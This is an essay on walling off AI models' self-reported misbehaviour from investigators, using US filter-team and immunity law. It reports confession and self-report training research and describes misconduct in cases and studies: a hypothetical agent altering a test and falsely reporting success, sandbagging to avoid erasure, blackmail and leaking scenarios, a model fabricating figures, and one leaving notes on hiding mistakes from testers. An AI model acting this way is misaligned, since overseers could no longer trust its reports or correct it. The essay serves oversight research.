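# Walled-off taint teams for investigating misbehaviour that an AI model reports about itself

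## What is a taint team, and why might an AI's confession need one?

A taint team, or filter team, is a group of lawyers and agents who handle legally protected material in a criminal investigation so that the people building the case never see it. American prosecutors typically set one up when a search turns up a suspect's correspondence with a lawyer. AI labs may come to need something similar. Researchers at OpenAI have trained a model to report its own misbehaviour, and a lab that asks for such reports has to decide who may read them and what consequences they may have. The proposal to give them to a taint team is based on an analogy with the law and is not an established practice in AI.

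### A coding agent alters a test

In a hypothetical case, a lab tells its coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs programs on its own, to repair a function that calculates shipping charges without changing the tests. One test expects a charge of 12.50, but the function keeps returning 12.05. After several failed repairs, the agent changes the expected figure in the test to 12.05 and reports that every test passes. The lab's software then asks it for a confession, which is a model's own report that it broke an instruction, rule or policy. The agent writes that it altered the test despite knowing the original figure was right, and that it did the same in a second file. A few days later, the lab starts investigating how the model behaves on coding jobs.

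The conduct, at least, is realistic. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) treats changes to tests and expected outputs as a separate category of cheating by coding agents. In *EvilGenie* (2025), Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld built a set of programming problems in which an agent can easily edit the test files, and saw explicit cheating by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

The lab starts its investigation with the log, the stored record of the model's inputs, outputs, reasoning text and tool calls (the commands it ran). It may also have a monitor, which is an automated system, often a language model, that reads another model's activity and flags misbehaviour. OpenAI uses one on its own coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site, OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of coding sessions in five months, and about 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity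 alerts that went to staff for review. Many of those conversations came from deliberate internal tests.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually shifts towards the kinds of answer that get high rewards. The system that assigns the rewards is called the grader, and it is often another language model. If the grader checks only whether the tests pass, altering the test gets the same reward as an honest repair. Rogero explains in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that successful cheating of this kind strengthens the tendency to cheat.

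### Who sees what

*The Role Government Filter Teams Play in Criminal Investigations* (Fox, Schrantz and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual legal arrangement. A filter team with no role in the investigation reviews the seized documents and removes anything that may be privileged (roughly, confidential exchanges between client and lawyer, and a lawyer's preparation for a case). The team may go to court over doubtful items, and the prosecutors get the rest. For searches of a lawyer's premises, *Obtaining Evidence*, a chapter of the Department of Justice's manual for federal prosecutors, bars the filter team from disclosing anything to the investigation until the attorney in charge of the filter team allows it.

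An AI lab might apply this rule by having the filter team hold the confession. The investigation team (the people and automated tools that build the case) would get the log with the confession removed, the code, the test results, and the output of any monitor that has not read the confession. The head of the filter team would have to approve the release of anything else, and could not pass on a summary, a hint about where to look, or a remark that the case is serious.

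Prosecutors' filter teams have to work out which of thousands of emails are privileged. The lab's filter team would have an easier sorting job, because the AI's confession arrives in a separate, labelled message. The harder part for this team is dealing with copies and traces of the confession elsewhere in the lab's systems.

### Exposure, taint and immunity

Exposure is any contact a person or model has with the protected material, including a summary of it. An investigator who opens the confession by mistake is exposed, and so is one who hears over lunch that the agent confessed. A monitor is also exposed if it reads the full log, including the confession at the end.

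Taint is the effect of the protected material on later evidence or decisions. In the invented case, it could work in two ways. The confession mentions a second file, so an investigator who reads it knows where to look. It also reveals the intent behind the first edit, which the log may not. Tests can contain mistakes that a programmer ought to correct, so a changed figure in a test file could be fraud or an honest correction. The Qwen Team similarly warns in *The Verification Horizon* that some changes to the software that runs the tests are legitimate. Someone who has read "I knew the original figure was right" is unlikely to judge that edit with an open mind. Gabor and colleagues found a language-model judge highly effective at spotting cheating in unambiguous cases. A confession would presumably influence a reader, human or machine, most in ambiguous ones.

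An investigator can read the confession without tainting the investigation, for example by reading it only after signing off the findings, but the absence of taint can be hard to prove. Mariella and Schwartz, two lawyers writing on filter teams, point out that prosecutors who have seen privileged material must be able to show that none of their later steps or charging decisions improperly rested on it, and a filter team exists largely to spare them that argument.

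Filter teams come mainly from the law of privilege, but the promise that a lab might make to a model looks more like one from the law of immunity. Use immunity is a promise not to use a statement itself against the person who made it. Derivative use is the use of leads or evidence found through the statement. The federal immunity statute, which the Department of Justice's *Derivative Use Immunity* reproduces, bars both uses. It covers compelled testimony and anything "directly or indirectly derived" from it, with exceptions for perjury, false statements and other failures to comply with the order to testify. The government may still prosecute the witness for the act they testified about if it can prove that its evidence came from a wholly independent source.

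If the lab promises the coding agent only use immunity, it may not cite the confession as its ground for restricting the model, but it may follow the confession's mention of the second file, find the altered test there, and cite that. If the promise also covers derivative use, the lab may not use the second file unless its investigators find it independently. They could do so fairly easily, because one of the detection methods in *EvilGenie* checks for edits to the test files and needs no explanation from the agent.

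The invented case also leaves out why the lab opened its investigation, which matters a great deal under a derivative-use promise. An investigation prompted by a routine check of edited files starts independently of the confession. But if the lab investigated because somebody read the confession, everything the investigators find arguably derives from it, however carefully the lab separates the teams afterwards.

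### What "used against the model" could mean

The statute was written for criminal cases against human witnesses. A lab has no criminal case to bring against a model, and the actions it can take are of quite different kinds.

The mildest is a lower reward, where the grader reads the confession and marks down the coding job. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that excludes this, because the confession is a separate output whose score never affects the score of the main answer. Retraining goes further. The lab collects confessed cases of test tampering and uses them to train the model out of the habit. Restriction leaves the model as it is but removes some of its access. According to Rogero, OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that its models had gained administrator control of an internal software system, revoked that access, and continued training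 them. Withdrawal takes the model out of service, and deletion destroys the weights, the stored numbers that make up the trained model. A withdrawn model can be returned to service, which is one reason Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* has the developer keep the weights of every deployed system unless the model asks otherwise.

Whether any of these harms a model is an open question. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden judges harm by the AI's own preferences, so removal from deployment counts as a harm if the AI had a preference against it. Most engineers would call retraining a bug fix, and a promise that forbade it would rule out one of the valuable uses of confessions. "Nothing will be held against you" is therefore too vague to keep. A promise has to name the consequences it covers, and OpenAI's covers reward during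 training.

### Two reasons for a wall

One reason to separate the teams is to keep the lab's promise and give later models a reason to confess. This can work through a simple mechanism or a more speculative one.

If confessing lowers the reward, reinforcement learning makes confessions rarer, whatever the model believes about promises. Rogero reports a similar effect: when developers build a monitor of a model's reasoning text into the training signal, the model can learn to disguise its reasoning and keep cheating. A lab could also penalise confessions by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which graders had access to reasoning text during part of training. The reviewer thought it unlikely, at a tentative 3%, that OpenAI's accident had taught the affected models to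 stop mentioning worrying goals, but thought the published evidence could not exclude it. Keeping confessions from graders guards against the same kind of accident.

Later models may learn from their training data how the lab treated earlier confessions and act accordingly, though this is speculative. Finnveden suggests that, in studies of AI welfare, a lab might assure an AI that certain information "won't be shared beyond a certain group of people" or turned against it in certain ways. This nearly describes a filter team combined with use immunity, though he offers it as one item in a long list of situations where honesty would matter and does not work out the procedure. It depends on models believing the assurance, and Forethought gives good grounds for doubt, because developers routinely deceive models in tests and select nearly everything a model has ever seen. A wall helps because it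 leaves a record. If a lab instead reads the confession and resolves to ignore it, nobody can check that it did, even if the lab is sincere.

The other reason, which doesn't depend on any promise, is that the lab wants evidence that would stand if the confession turned out to be wrong. OpenAI reports cases of models breaking an instruction without confessing, and of models complying but confessing anyway. An agent might misremember the shipping job and confess to an edit that was a proper correction. If the monitor has read that confession and agrees with it, the lab has learned very little, because the confession may have influenced the monitor's verdict. A verdict reached from the log alone gives the lab a separate account of the event to compare with the confession.

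Labs already rely on this kind of comparison. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI claims that its internal monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. The claim is meaningful only if the monitor had not seen the employees' reports. But withholding confessions from a monitor has a drawback, because they may help it catch misbehaviour. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed confessions to a monitor, and detection improved in some tests and got worse in many others.

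Keeping a promise to a model and getting independent evidence are separate aims. A lab that promised its models nothing would still want independent evidence. A lab could also keep a promise about consequences, but if it gave its monitors every confession, it would have no independent check on whether the confessions were true. The Department of Justice uses filter teams for a similar pair of purposes, to protect privilege and to keep exposure to privileged material from compromising the investigation. On the second, the Department worries mainly about losing the case, while a lab would worry about getting the facts wrong.

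### Where the analogy is weak

A model has no recognised legal right at stake. The immunity statute refers to a "witness" and a "criminal case", but a coding agent is not a witness and will not be prosecuted. The government grants immunity to get testimony that a witness could otherwise refuse to give, and in exchange it limits how it uses that testimony. A model has no legal right to refuse, so a lab has no equivalent reason to offer it immunity. Forethought notes that no law even protects an AI system from being defrauded. It is also unclear who the witness would be. The running copy of the model that wrote the confession may stop when the job ends, while retraining or deletion would affect the weights it shares with every other copy.

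The lab is also both investigator and judge. Critics already say this of prosecutors. Podgor and Metcalf (2023), in *The Fox Guarding the Henhouse*, object to the government reviewing privileged material itself, and Mariella and Schwartz observe that the filter and prosecution teams belong to the same department and are not truly walled off. Still, a court can reject the prosecutors' procedure or appoint an outsider, called a special master, to sort the material. Fox and colleagues list disqualified prosecutors, mistrials and dismissed indictments among the results when a filter team fails. If the lab's filter team fails, there are consequences only if the lab decides to impose them. An outside auditor could provide some independent oversight, but only on terms the lab had accepted.

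Finally, the lab owns all the evidence: the log, the code, the monitor, the weights, and the confession, which exists only because the lab's own software asked for it. This makes the wall easier to build than in a criminal case, because the lab usually has the independent evidence in storage already. It also makes the wall easier to get around. Unlike a prosecutor questioning a witness, the lab can restart the model from the same point in the log and ask for the confession again, this time without promising anything, and only the lab's own policy prevents this.

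## How do models confess, and what are they promised?

OpenAI published its confession method in December 2025 with a promise that nothing in a confession would count against the model during training. Three other researchers later trained agents to call a reporting tool while misbehaving, but made the agents no such promise or any other. A filter team might have to handle either kind of report. Before restricting who can see these reports, a lab would want to know how often they are wrong and what it has already said it will do with them.

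### A report after the answer

In OpenAI's method, the model first answers the user as usual. The lab then sends it a system message, an instruction from whoever runs the model rather than from the user, asking for a report on that answer. The model must first list every instruction, constraint and objective, stated or implied, that the answer should have satisfied. It then assesses whether the answer satisfied each one, and finally reports any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.

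The coding agent from the shipping example would list the instruction to leave the tests alone, mark it as broken, and point to the figure it changed from 12.50 to 12.05. If it had doubted whether 12.50 was right, that doubt would go in the third part.

A separate grader scores the confession on whether its list is complete, its assessment is accurate and it covers the uncertainties. OpenAI uses this score only to train the confession. The main answer has its own reward, based on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, style and safety. An agent that got full marks by altering a test therefore keeps them after admitting it, and earns a second reward for the admission. Barak and colleagues, who worked on the method, compare this to an anonymous tip line where culprits can turn themselves in, collect the reward and keep what they gained from the offence.

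In practice, the model may not receive both rewards for the same piece of work. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI ran confession training 25% of the time, and during it trained the model on its report, not on the task. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the same split but says the percentage is unspecified.

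The grader usually has no independent record of what the model did. OpenAI designed the method for tasks where nobody has a definitive label for whether the model complied, so the grader has to judge whether the confession is convincing and well supported. This works only if telling the truth is easier for the model than inventing a story the grader will accept.

Barak and colleagues explain why training might favour honest confessions even when it favours hacking. Suppose that a model facing a hard coding problem has a 10% chance of writing a solution that passes the tests and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a hack. Hacking earns more reward on average, so training favours it. For the confession, if the grader accepts a false denial with probability *q* and an honest admission with probability *p*, honesty earns more whenever *p* is greater than *q*. Even if *q* is 50%, *p* should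 be well above that, because an admission that points to the altered line is easy to check.

The argument is weaker for subtle misbehaviour. If the offence is hard to spot and hard to explain, the grader might accept a denial 99% of the time and a complicated admission only 95% of the time, so training would favour the denial.

### How often the confessions were right

OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of its reasoning models, that it had trained to confess. The tests used tasks that differed from the model's training and were designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as hacking, scheming, breaking instructions and hallucinating (making up facts). Each case had one of four outcomes, depending on whether the model complied and whether it confessed to not complying. Averaged across the tests, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases.

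This figure is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well and had nothing to confess. A model that misbehaved in 4.4% of cases and never admitted it would get the same score. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* also reports a stricter measure, which is how often the model confessed when it had misbehaved. It did so at least half the time in 11 of the 12 tests, and less than half the time in the other.

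The same article breaks down the results for the five hallucination tests:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11% | 42.2% |

These shares add up to only 95.3%, so at least one is wrong or some cases are missing, and anything calculated from them is approximate. Based on the reported shares, about 7% of the hallucinations went unconfessed. If the missing cases were all unconfessed hallucinations, the figure would be about 16%.

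The false confessions matter more for an investigation. The model confessed in about half of all cases and confessed falsely in 11% of all cases, so roughly one confession in five admitted to a hallucination that hadn't happened. Hallucination is probably a hard test, though, because a model may be unable to tell whether it remembered a fact or made it up. A coding agent can check the log to see which files it edited, so I expect fewer false confessions of test tampering.

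OpenAI attributes most errors in confessions to confusion, for instance about ambiguous instructions, rather than to an attempt to mislead. This is encouraging about the model's honesty, but a confused confession can mislead an investigator just as badly as a dishonest one.

Barak and colleagues later examined how much the training contributed, using a newer, somewhat improved version of the training. A separate judge model, given a definition of the bad behaviour in each test, sorted the confessions by whether they named the behaviour as the cause of a broken objective, mentioned it elsewhere in the report, expressed uncertainty about it, left it out, or denied it. Where the bad behaviour had occurred, training made the model much more likely to name it as the cause of a broken objective and less likely to say it was unsure. Where it hadn't occurred, training made little difference, because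 the untrained model already tended to deny it or leave it out. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect more thorough reports rather than more honest ones.

Results on one test, of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), seemed to get worse with training. VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI* describes a version in which the model learns that a score above 50% will lead to the erasure of its knowledge, answers half the questions wrongly, and confesses that "we sabotaged half of them." In Barak and colleagues' own test, a score above 50% meant the lab would not deploy the model. When they read through the apparent failures, they found mostly borderline cases, in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the threshold.

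So a confession can disclose the act but not the motive. In the shipping example, the worry was that the confession would settle the question of intent for anyone who read it. If an agent confessed only "I changed the expected figure", investigators would learn little that they couldn't get from the log.

In other cases, the confession may contain much that the log lacks. OpenAI found that confessions still worked when the model had produced its answer without any written reasoning. If an agent leaves no reasoning text, its confession may be the only account of why it acted, and investigators barred from seeing the confession would have to infer the motive from the edits alone.

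Barak and colleagues also point out that the report's fixed form limits what a model discloses. A model might answer every question honestly and never mention a problem that the lab had not thought to ask about.

### When the grader is easy to fool

In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences with set numbers of words. In one example, the user wanted a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model didn't count reliably, but it put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, and the grader tended to accept the labels as correct.

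As training went on, the model exploited this more, and the grader got worse at recognising answers that broke the rule. Although the same weak grader scored the confessions, the model admitted more and more often that its sentences had the wrong length, eventually in nearly 100% of the cases where it had failed. In the chef example, it admitted that its first sentence did not seem to have 12 words.

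This is good evidence that separate rewards can keep a confession honest even as the model comes to cheat in its main answer. The case also favours the method, because a wrong word count is simple to admit and even a poor grader can check one sentence once the model has pointed to it. The same is true of tampering with a single line of a test file. A plan spread over hundreds of individually harmless steps would be much harder to confess convincingly. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept, with limited computation and data.

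### Reporting in the act

In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) instead gave the agent a tool called "report_scheming" and trained it to call the tool at the moment it does something covert. In the shipping example, the agent would edit the test file and submit a report in the same stretch of work, before anybody asked. The report would be in the middle of the log, which makes it harder to separate than a message at the end.

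The researchers built 45 artificial environments in which an agent had a main task from a user and instructions to pursue a hidden side task. They recorded the agent at work, and a labeller who knew the full instructions identified each tool call that served the side task. The researchers then inserted a call to the reporting tool next to each of these. After filtering, they had about 400 pairs of contrasting examples for each model, and they fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on those pairs. There was no reward for honesty and no bargain. Lee and colleagues say they wanted only to attach a small habit to the act of scheming, which they hoped a model would find hard to suppress, and were not trying to make the model honest or change its goals.

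They tested three models in 15 environments that had played no part in the training, covering programming, system administration and office work. Their main measure was the rate of undetected successful attacks, where an attack means carrying out the hidden side task:

P(attack succeeds) × P(attack goes undetected, given that it succeeds)

The rate fell from 56% to 6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from 33% to 14% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, and from 41% to 9% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Like OpenAI's 4.4%, these are shares of all runs. After the training, the agents were about as willing and able to carry out the side task as before, so the rate fell because more attacks were detected. If GPT-4.1 still succeeded in 56% of runs, it must have reported roughly nine in ten of its successful attacks.

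False alarms were close to zero when the agent was doing honest work, far below the rate of false confessions in the hallucination tests. The comparison is not quite fair, because an agent following a hidden instruction has access to that instruction. Still, it suggests that false confessions depend on the task and design, and that a lab could not assume one error rate for every confession.

These agents misbehaved on instruction, whereas labs worry about agents that do so of their own accord. Lee and colleagues therefore also tested a model that manages a company's inbox and discovers that an executive wants to replace it. Nobody tells it to misbehave, but it has the chance to blackmail the executive, leak confidential information or cancel an emergency rescue. Models trained to report their misbehaviour still tended to do so in this setting, and more training examples strengthened the tendency.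 In one case, the agent forwarded confidential material to a competitor and also called the reporting tool. Adversarial prompts can lower the rate of reporting, and the researchers got the most robust results by combining the tool with a monitor.

When set to raise false alarms on 5% of honest runs, the monitor missed 38% to 46% of the attacks that the agents reported. The tool did better where each step looked innocent, such as a hidden security flaw in otherwise normal code, or a preference for one airline's expensive flights. The monitor did as well or better where a single action revealed the attack, such as downloading malware.

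If the agent's own report is the only sign of an attack, a filter team that keeps any knowledge of the report from investigators may leave them with no reason to open a case.

### What the promise covers

OpenAI makes its promise in two forms. The broad one, that "nothing the model says in its confession is held against it during training," could cover anything a lab does to a model in training because of what it confessed. The narrow one is the rule on rewards, which keeps the two scores separate and so only prevents a confession from lowering the model's score for the job.

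The researchers' comparisons also suggest more protection than the method gives. VentureBeat quotes them likening it to the Catholic Church's "seal of confession", which forbids a priest to repeat what he hears. But OpenAI describes confessions as mainly a tool for monitoring and diagnosis, so somebody or something has to read them. The comparison to an anonymous tip line is also misleading, because each confession is about a particular answer from a particular model.

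Neither version protects an inaccurate or incomplete confession. If the shipping agent admits to altering one file but leaves out the second, the confession grader can lower its score, much as a witness given immunity under the statute can still be prosecuted for perjury.

It is less clear whether the promises allow repairs. Suppose an engineer reads the confession, realises that the grader has been rewarding altered tests, and adds an automatic check for edits to test files. The agent keeps its reward for the shipping job but gets a low one the next time it alters a test. Such repairs are presumably part of what OpenAI means by diagnosis, and they are a very good reason to collect confessions. They are also derivative use, because the lab has followed a lead from the confession and changed the model's training accordingly. The rule on rewards permits this, but whether the broad promise does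 depends on whether "what the model says" includes facts that a reader can find by following up on it.

OpenAI's explanation of the missing labels points towards the permissive reading. OpenAI notes that if researchers knew for certain that a model had broken a rule, they could penalise the violation directly and wouldn't need a confession. But a confession that points to an altered file is one way to find out for certain. The rule on rewards doesn't stop a lab from checking the file, confirming the violation and penalising the model based on the file.

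ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions may become less effective if a lab uses them to train away bad behaviour, because this selects for malicious models that keep quiet as well as for honest, harmless ones. I think the danger depends largely on how the lab uses the confessions. If they lead it to add a check for edited test files, the check catches every agent that alters a test, whether or not it confessed, so silence gives no advantage. If the lab instead penalises only the cases that were confessed, the agents that said nothing escape. A complete ban on derivative use would forbid both approaches, and losing the first would remove much of the practical value of asking for confessions.

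OpenAI's promise applies only "during training", so it doesn't cover deployment. VentureBeat describes a system that could use a confession to flag or reject the model's answer, or send it to a person for review. These actions wouldn't break the promise, even though the confession directly causes them, because they don't affect a training reward. The promise also doesn't mention restricting the model's access, withdrawing it from service or deleting it. Under OpenAI's wording, a lab could take the shipping agent off coding work and cite the confession as its reason.

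Although OpenAI's method rewards confessions separately, it trains the same weights that the model uses for its normal work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that training the model to confess could therefore, in theory, make it worse at that work. The paper instead puts the honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the lab switches off while the model does its main task. Training the adapter then cannot change how the model behaves with the adapter off. This separates the training more fully than OpenAI's method does, but the lab's staff can still use the persona's report in the same ways as any other confession.

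OpenAI's results also come from tests in which confessing did not count against the model on the main task. We can't tell from them whether a model would keep confessing at the same rate after a long period in which confessions regularly led to blocked answers, new checks and lost permissions. A lab that wanted to rely on the published figures would have to keep its conditions close to those of the tests.

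### From experiment to policy

Confessions began as a research tool. Particle News' *OpenAI tests confession channel to get AI models to admit misbehavior* reported that OpenAI had not deployed them in ChatGPT. In January 2026, Barak and colleagues proposed adding confession training to all the reinforcement learning OpenAI uses to produce its models, not just to special safety exercises. They argued that this was possible because the confession grader needs no definitive labels. It would generate confessions about ordinary work on a large scale, and OpenAI would need some policy on who reads them.

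OpenAI has since made a related commitment. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, it adopted a framework in September 2026 for publishing "misalignment reports" more quickly, and described six incidents. In one, a model used an exposed access key without permission, failed to find the earnings figures it was looking for, and made them up. OpenAI also disclosed that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol had repeatedly added instructions for its future iterations on how to hide mistakes or unusual behaviour from testers.

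Those notes are nearly the opposite of a confession, and they give reason for caution about assuming that the honesty seen in experiments will hold in full-scale training. The framework covers what the company tells the public about its models. A commitment about what the company may do with a model's report on itself would be a separate document, and no lab appears to have published one.

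## How do filter teams work in privilege review, and why do courts limit them?

When federal prosecutors in the United States expect a search to turn up protected material, they usually put such commitments in a written filter protocol, which sets out who will read the material, who may object and what the investigation team may eventually see. Judges can approve, rewrite or reject a protocol, and their opinions describe in detail how filter teams go wrong.

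Most filter-team protocols protect attorney-client privilege, which lets clients keep confidential exchanges with their lawyers secret and stop others from revealing them. The privilege exists so that clients will speak openly. A lab that wants candid confessions from its AI models has a similar reason to protect those confessions.

### From seizure to release

In June 2019, federal agents searched a Baltimore law firm because they suspected one of its lawyers of obstructing an investigation into a client. Judge King's 2019 opinion, *In re Search Warrant Issued June 13, 2019*, describes the filter protocol step by step.

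Fifteen agents, all from the filter team, spent six hours at the firm and copied the contents of the lawyer's phone and computer, including every email. The government said sorting the emails on the premises would have been impractical.

Filter teams often use search terms to sort documents first. In a later Fourth Circuit case, the protocol had the filter team start by running a long list of terms related to privilege. Terms can also limit a search to relevant documents. The Baltimore firm asked the agents to copy only the emails that contained the client's name or other relevant words, but the agents refused. Prosecutors argued afterwards that giving the firm their search terms would have shown the suspect what they were looking for, and that searching by terms might have missed relevant emails.

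The filter team then read what the agents had taken. The team consisted of tax and drug agents, forensic examiners, two support staff, and prosecutors from the US attorney's office in Greenbelt, Maryland. None of them worked on the underlying investigation, whose prosecutors worked in the same US attorney's Baltimore office. The filter team's prosecutors could send any document the team decided was not privileged straight to the investigation team. They sorted the remaining documents that fell within the warrant into three groups: privileged throughout, privileged but usable with parts blacked out, and possibly privileged. A document might be only possibly privileged because an exception could apply, such as the one for clients who use a lawyer to commit a crime or fraud.

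The suspect's counsel received copies of the partly usable and doubtful documents and could agree to their release or object. If the two sides disagreed, a court would decide what the filter team could release.

The firm could therefore object only to the release of documents that the filter team had flagged. If the team wrongly decided that a letter was not privileged, the letter went to the prosecutors without anyone asking the firm.

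### The department's minimum rules

Section 9-13.420 of the Department of Justice's manual covers searches of the premises of lawyers who are themselves under investigation. AGG's *A Tainted Practice?*, an undated law firm article, quotes its rules on filter teams. The rules keep the team out of the investigation and leave disclosures to the attorney in charge. They also require instructions before the search, including procedures to limit the intrusion into privileged material. The filter lawyers should be available to advise the agents during the search but should not take part in it.

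Prosecutors also need permission before they ask a judge for the warrant. According to the Department of Justice's *Clarification to JM 9-13.420* (2020), a US attorney or an assistant attorney general must approve the application, and the prosecutor must consult the department's Criminal Division. Under the memo, the consultation could not end until the deputy attorney general's office had had a chance to comment, except in an emergency.

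All these checks are internal. Steptoe's *DOJ Taint Teams Pose Privilege Risks For Defendants*, an article from another law firm, notes that the manual does not require prosecutors to let the documents' owner review the ones the filter team considers unprivileged. The manual recommends sharing them with the defendant only where this would not impede the investigation. A filter team could therefore follow the manual and still give prosecutors a privileged letter without its owner finding out.

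### Errors that nobody can catch

The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a protocol for this reason in 2006. A grand jury (a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges) had demanded documents from the new management of Venture Holdings, a bankrupt car-parts supplier that Larry Winget had owned. Everyone agreed that Winget's own privilege, or that of his other companies, might cover some of the documents.

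Winget wanted his lawyers to check the documents first. The government proposed a filter team with at least one postal inspector and at least one prosecutor from the same office as the prosecutors on the case. The team would return clearly privileged documents to the company and send doubtful ones to the court, with copies of both to Winget. It would give documents it considered clearly unprivileged directly to the investigators and the grand jury. The trial court approved the filter team.

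Chief Judge Boggs (2006), in *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, reversed that decision, mainly because of how the protocol dealt with mistakes. If the filter team wrongly marked a document as privileged, the government lost some evidence, and its own lawyers were in a position to notice. But if the team wrongly marked a document as unprivileged, Winget would never see the mistake and could not object. Under Winget's proposal, both kinds of mistake could be corrected. His lawyers would list every document they withheld, with a reason, in a privilege log, and the government could challenge any entry.

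Boggs also thought that a filter team's mistakes would tend to hurt Winget. Government lawyers may take a narrower view of privilege than the suspect's lawyers, and they have an interest in the investigation succeeding as well as in protecting privilege. He cited the prosecution of Manuel Noriega, in which a filter team gave investigators tapes of obviously privileged conversations between a client and his lawyers.

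Under the replacement procedure, a special master, rather than either side, would do the first sorting by searching the documents for the names of lawyers and law firms on a list that Winget supplied and the court approved. Documents with none of the names would go to the grand jury at once, and Winget's lawyers would review the rest and log their privilege claims. Boggs accepted that suspects have a motive to stall, so he reminded the trial court that it could set deadlines and punish delay.

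This ruling was narrower than the categorical rejection of filter teams that Steptoe describes. The government did not yet have Winget's documents, and Boggs distinguished that situation from cases in which agents had already seized the files. In those cases, he wrote, a filter team respects privilege, because otherwise the investigators might sort the files themselves. An AI lab is nearly always in the same position as those agents, because its own systems record the model's confession.

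### Approval before anyone could object

The Fourth Circuit stopped the filter team in the Baltimore case even though the government had the documents. Judge King, writing for all three judges, found that the trial court should have blocked the team's review and that a magistrate judge (a junior federal judge who handles warrants and similar matters) or a special master should review the documents instead.

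One reason was that the protocol gave the filter team a judge's job. When a lawyer and the government dispute whether a document is privileged, a court has to decide. It may not delegate that decision to the executive branch, especially when the executive branch is a party to the dispute. The protocol even let paralegals and agents label documents as unprivileged, though a prosecutor had to forward them.

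King also objected to the timing. The magistrate judge had approved the protocol five days before the search, after hearing only from the prosecutors, so she could not have known what the agents would take. The agents took about 52,000 emails, and when the firm searched them for the client's surname, it found 116. The other 99.8% were neither to nor from the client and did not mention the name, and many contained privileged information about other clients. If the firm and its clients had been able to speak at a hearing, the judge might well have refused the filter team.

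King contrasted this with the search of Michael Cohen's office in New York in 2018. The court held a hearing four days after that search, before the filter team had read anything. It heard from Cohen's lawyer and the lawyer for his main client, and eventually appointed a special master.

The Baltimore filter team also looked unfair. The US attorney for Maryland was investigating or prosecuting some of the firm's other clients, and the filter team's prosecutors worked for him. King doubted that a reasonable member of the public would expect them to forget anything useful they read. The government never gave up the right to use such material under the plain-view doctrine, which lets an officer who is lawfully looking for one thing seize another that is obviously incriminating. The tax and drug agents might also find it hard to withhold evidence of a crime from their own superiors.

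These concerns go further than those in Winget's case. Boggs worried mainly that a privileged document would get past the filter team to the prosecutors. King thought the review itself harmed the firm and its clients, even if nothing got past the team, because government lawyers had read confidential messages and nobody could undo that.

Filter teams can also leak documents by mistake. In *Elbaz*, another Maryland case, a filter team had wrongly given prosecutors thousands of potentially privileged documents, and the prosecutors examined some of them. The court issued its opinion on those mistakes a week after the magistrate judge approved the Baltimore protocol.

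The ruling leaves some room for filter teams. During the appeal, the trial court had changed the protocol so that the team could not release any documents, even those it considered unprivileged, without the firm's consent or a court order. In a separate opinion, Judge Rushing noted that her colleagues had not said the team took over a judge's role under this version. She agreed that the team had to stop, but based that conclusion on the unusual facts of the case.

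### Letting the holder go first

In 2021, the Eleventh Circuit approved a filter team under a protocol that let the holder (the person or company entitled to claim privilege) review the documents first. The FBI had searched the Optima group of companies' Miami offices, where in-house lawyers had worked, in a money-laundering investigation run from Ohio. Agents seized material including the companies' internal servers.

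In the Eleventh Circuit case *In re Sealed Search Warrant* (2021), the original protocol had the filter team set aside communications to or from a lawyer and give everything else to the investigators. The team needed a court order to release any lawyer's communication that it thought was not privileged. This was stricter than the Baltimore protocol in one way, but the companies pointed out that privileged documents do not always have a lawyer as sender or recipient. For instance, a manager may pass on legal advice to a colleague, or an employee may prepare notes for a lawsuit. The companies were already defending a civil suit in Delaware over much the same events, so a leak could have shown the government their defence.

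The magistrate judge held a hearing and rewrote the protocol:

1. The government copies the seized material and gives it to the companies in batches.
2. Within 45 days of receiving each batch, the companies release the unprivileged documents to the investigation team and send the filter team a log of the rest.
3. The filter team may read anything on the log and challenge the claim of privilege.
4. The two sides try to settle each challenge, and the court or a special master rules on those they cannot settle.
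5. The filter team releases a logged document only if the companies agree or they lose the ruling.

He also required the filter team's members to come from outside the Cleveland branch office running the case and not to share an immediate supervisor with anyone on the investigation team.

The companies appealed, arguing that nobody in government should read a logged document until a court had rejected the claim of privilege. The Eleventh Circuit said the question was "not even close." The companies had cited no case that gave privilege holders so much protection, and the new protocol had none of the faults that Boggs and King had identified. The privilege holder reviewed the files first, so the filter team could not release a privileged document by overlooking it. A court would settle disputes, and the magistrate judge had heard both sides before anyone reviewed the files. The companies also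 did not claim that most of the seized material was both privileged and irrelevant.

The new protocol gave the first decision about privilege to the companies' own lawyers, who had every reason to be careful because a mistake would hurt their clients. A filter team has much less to lose from the same mistake. The court said the protocol left no possibility of privileged documents reaching the investigators by mistake. That is a little too strong, because the lawyers could still overlook an email on the servers and release it.

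It did not keep the documents private from the government, because filter lawyers could still read every document on the log. That is the kind of harm that troubled King in the Baltimore case. The Eleventh Circuit accepted it as long as the filter lawyers could not pass the documents on without consent or a ruling.

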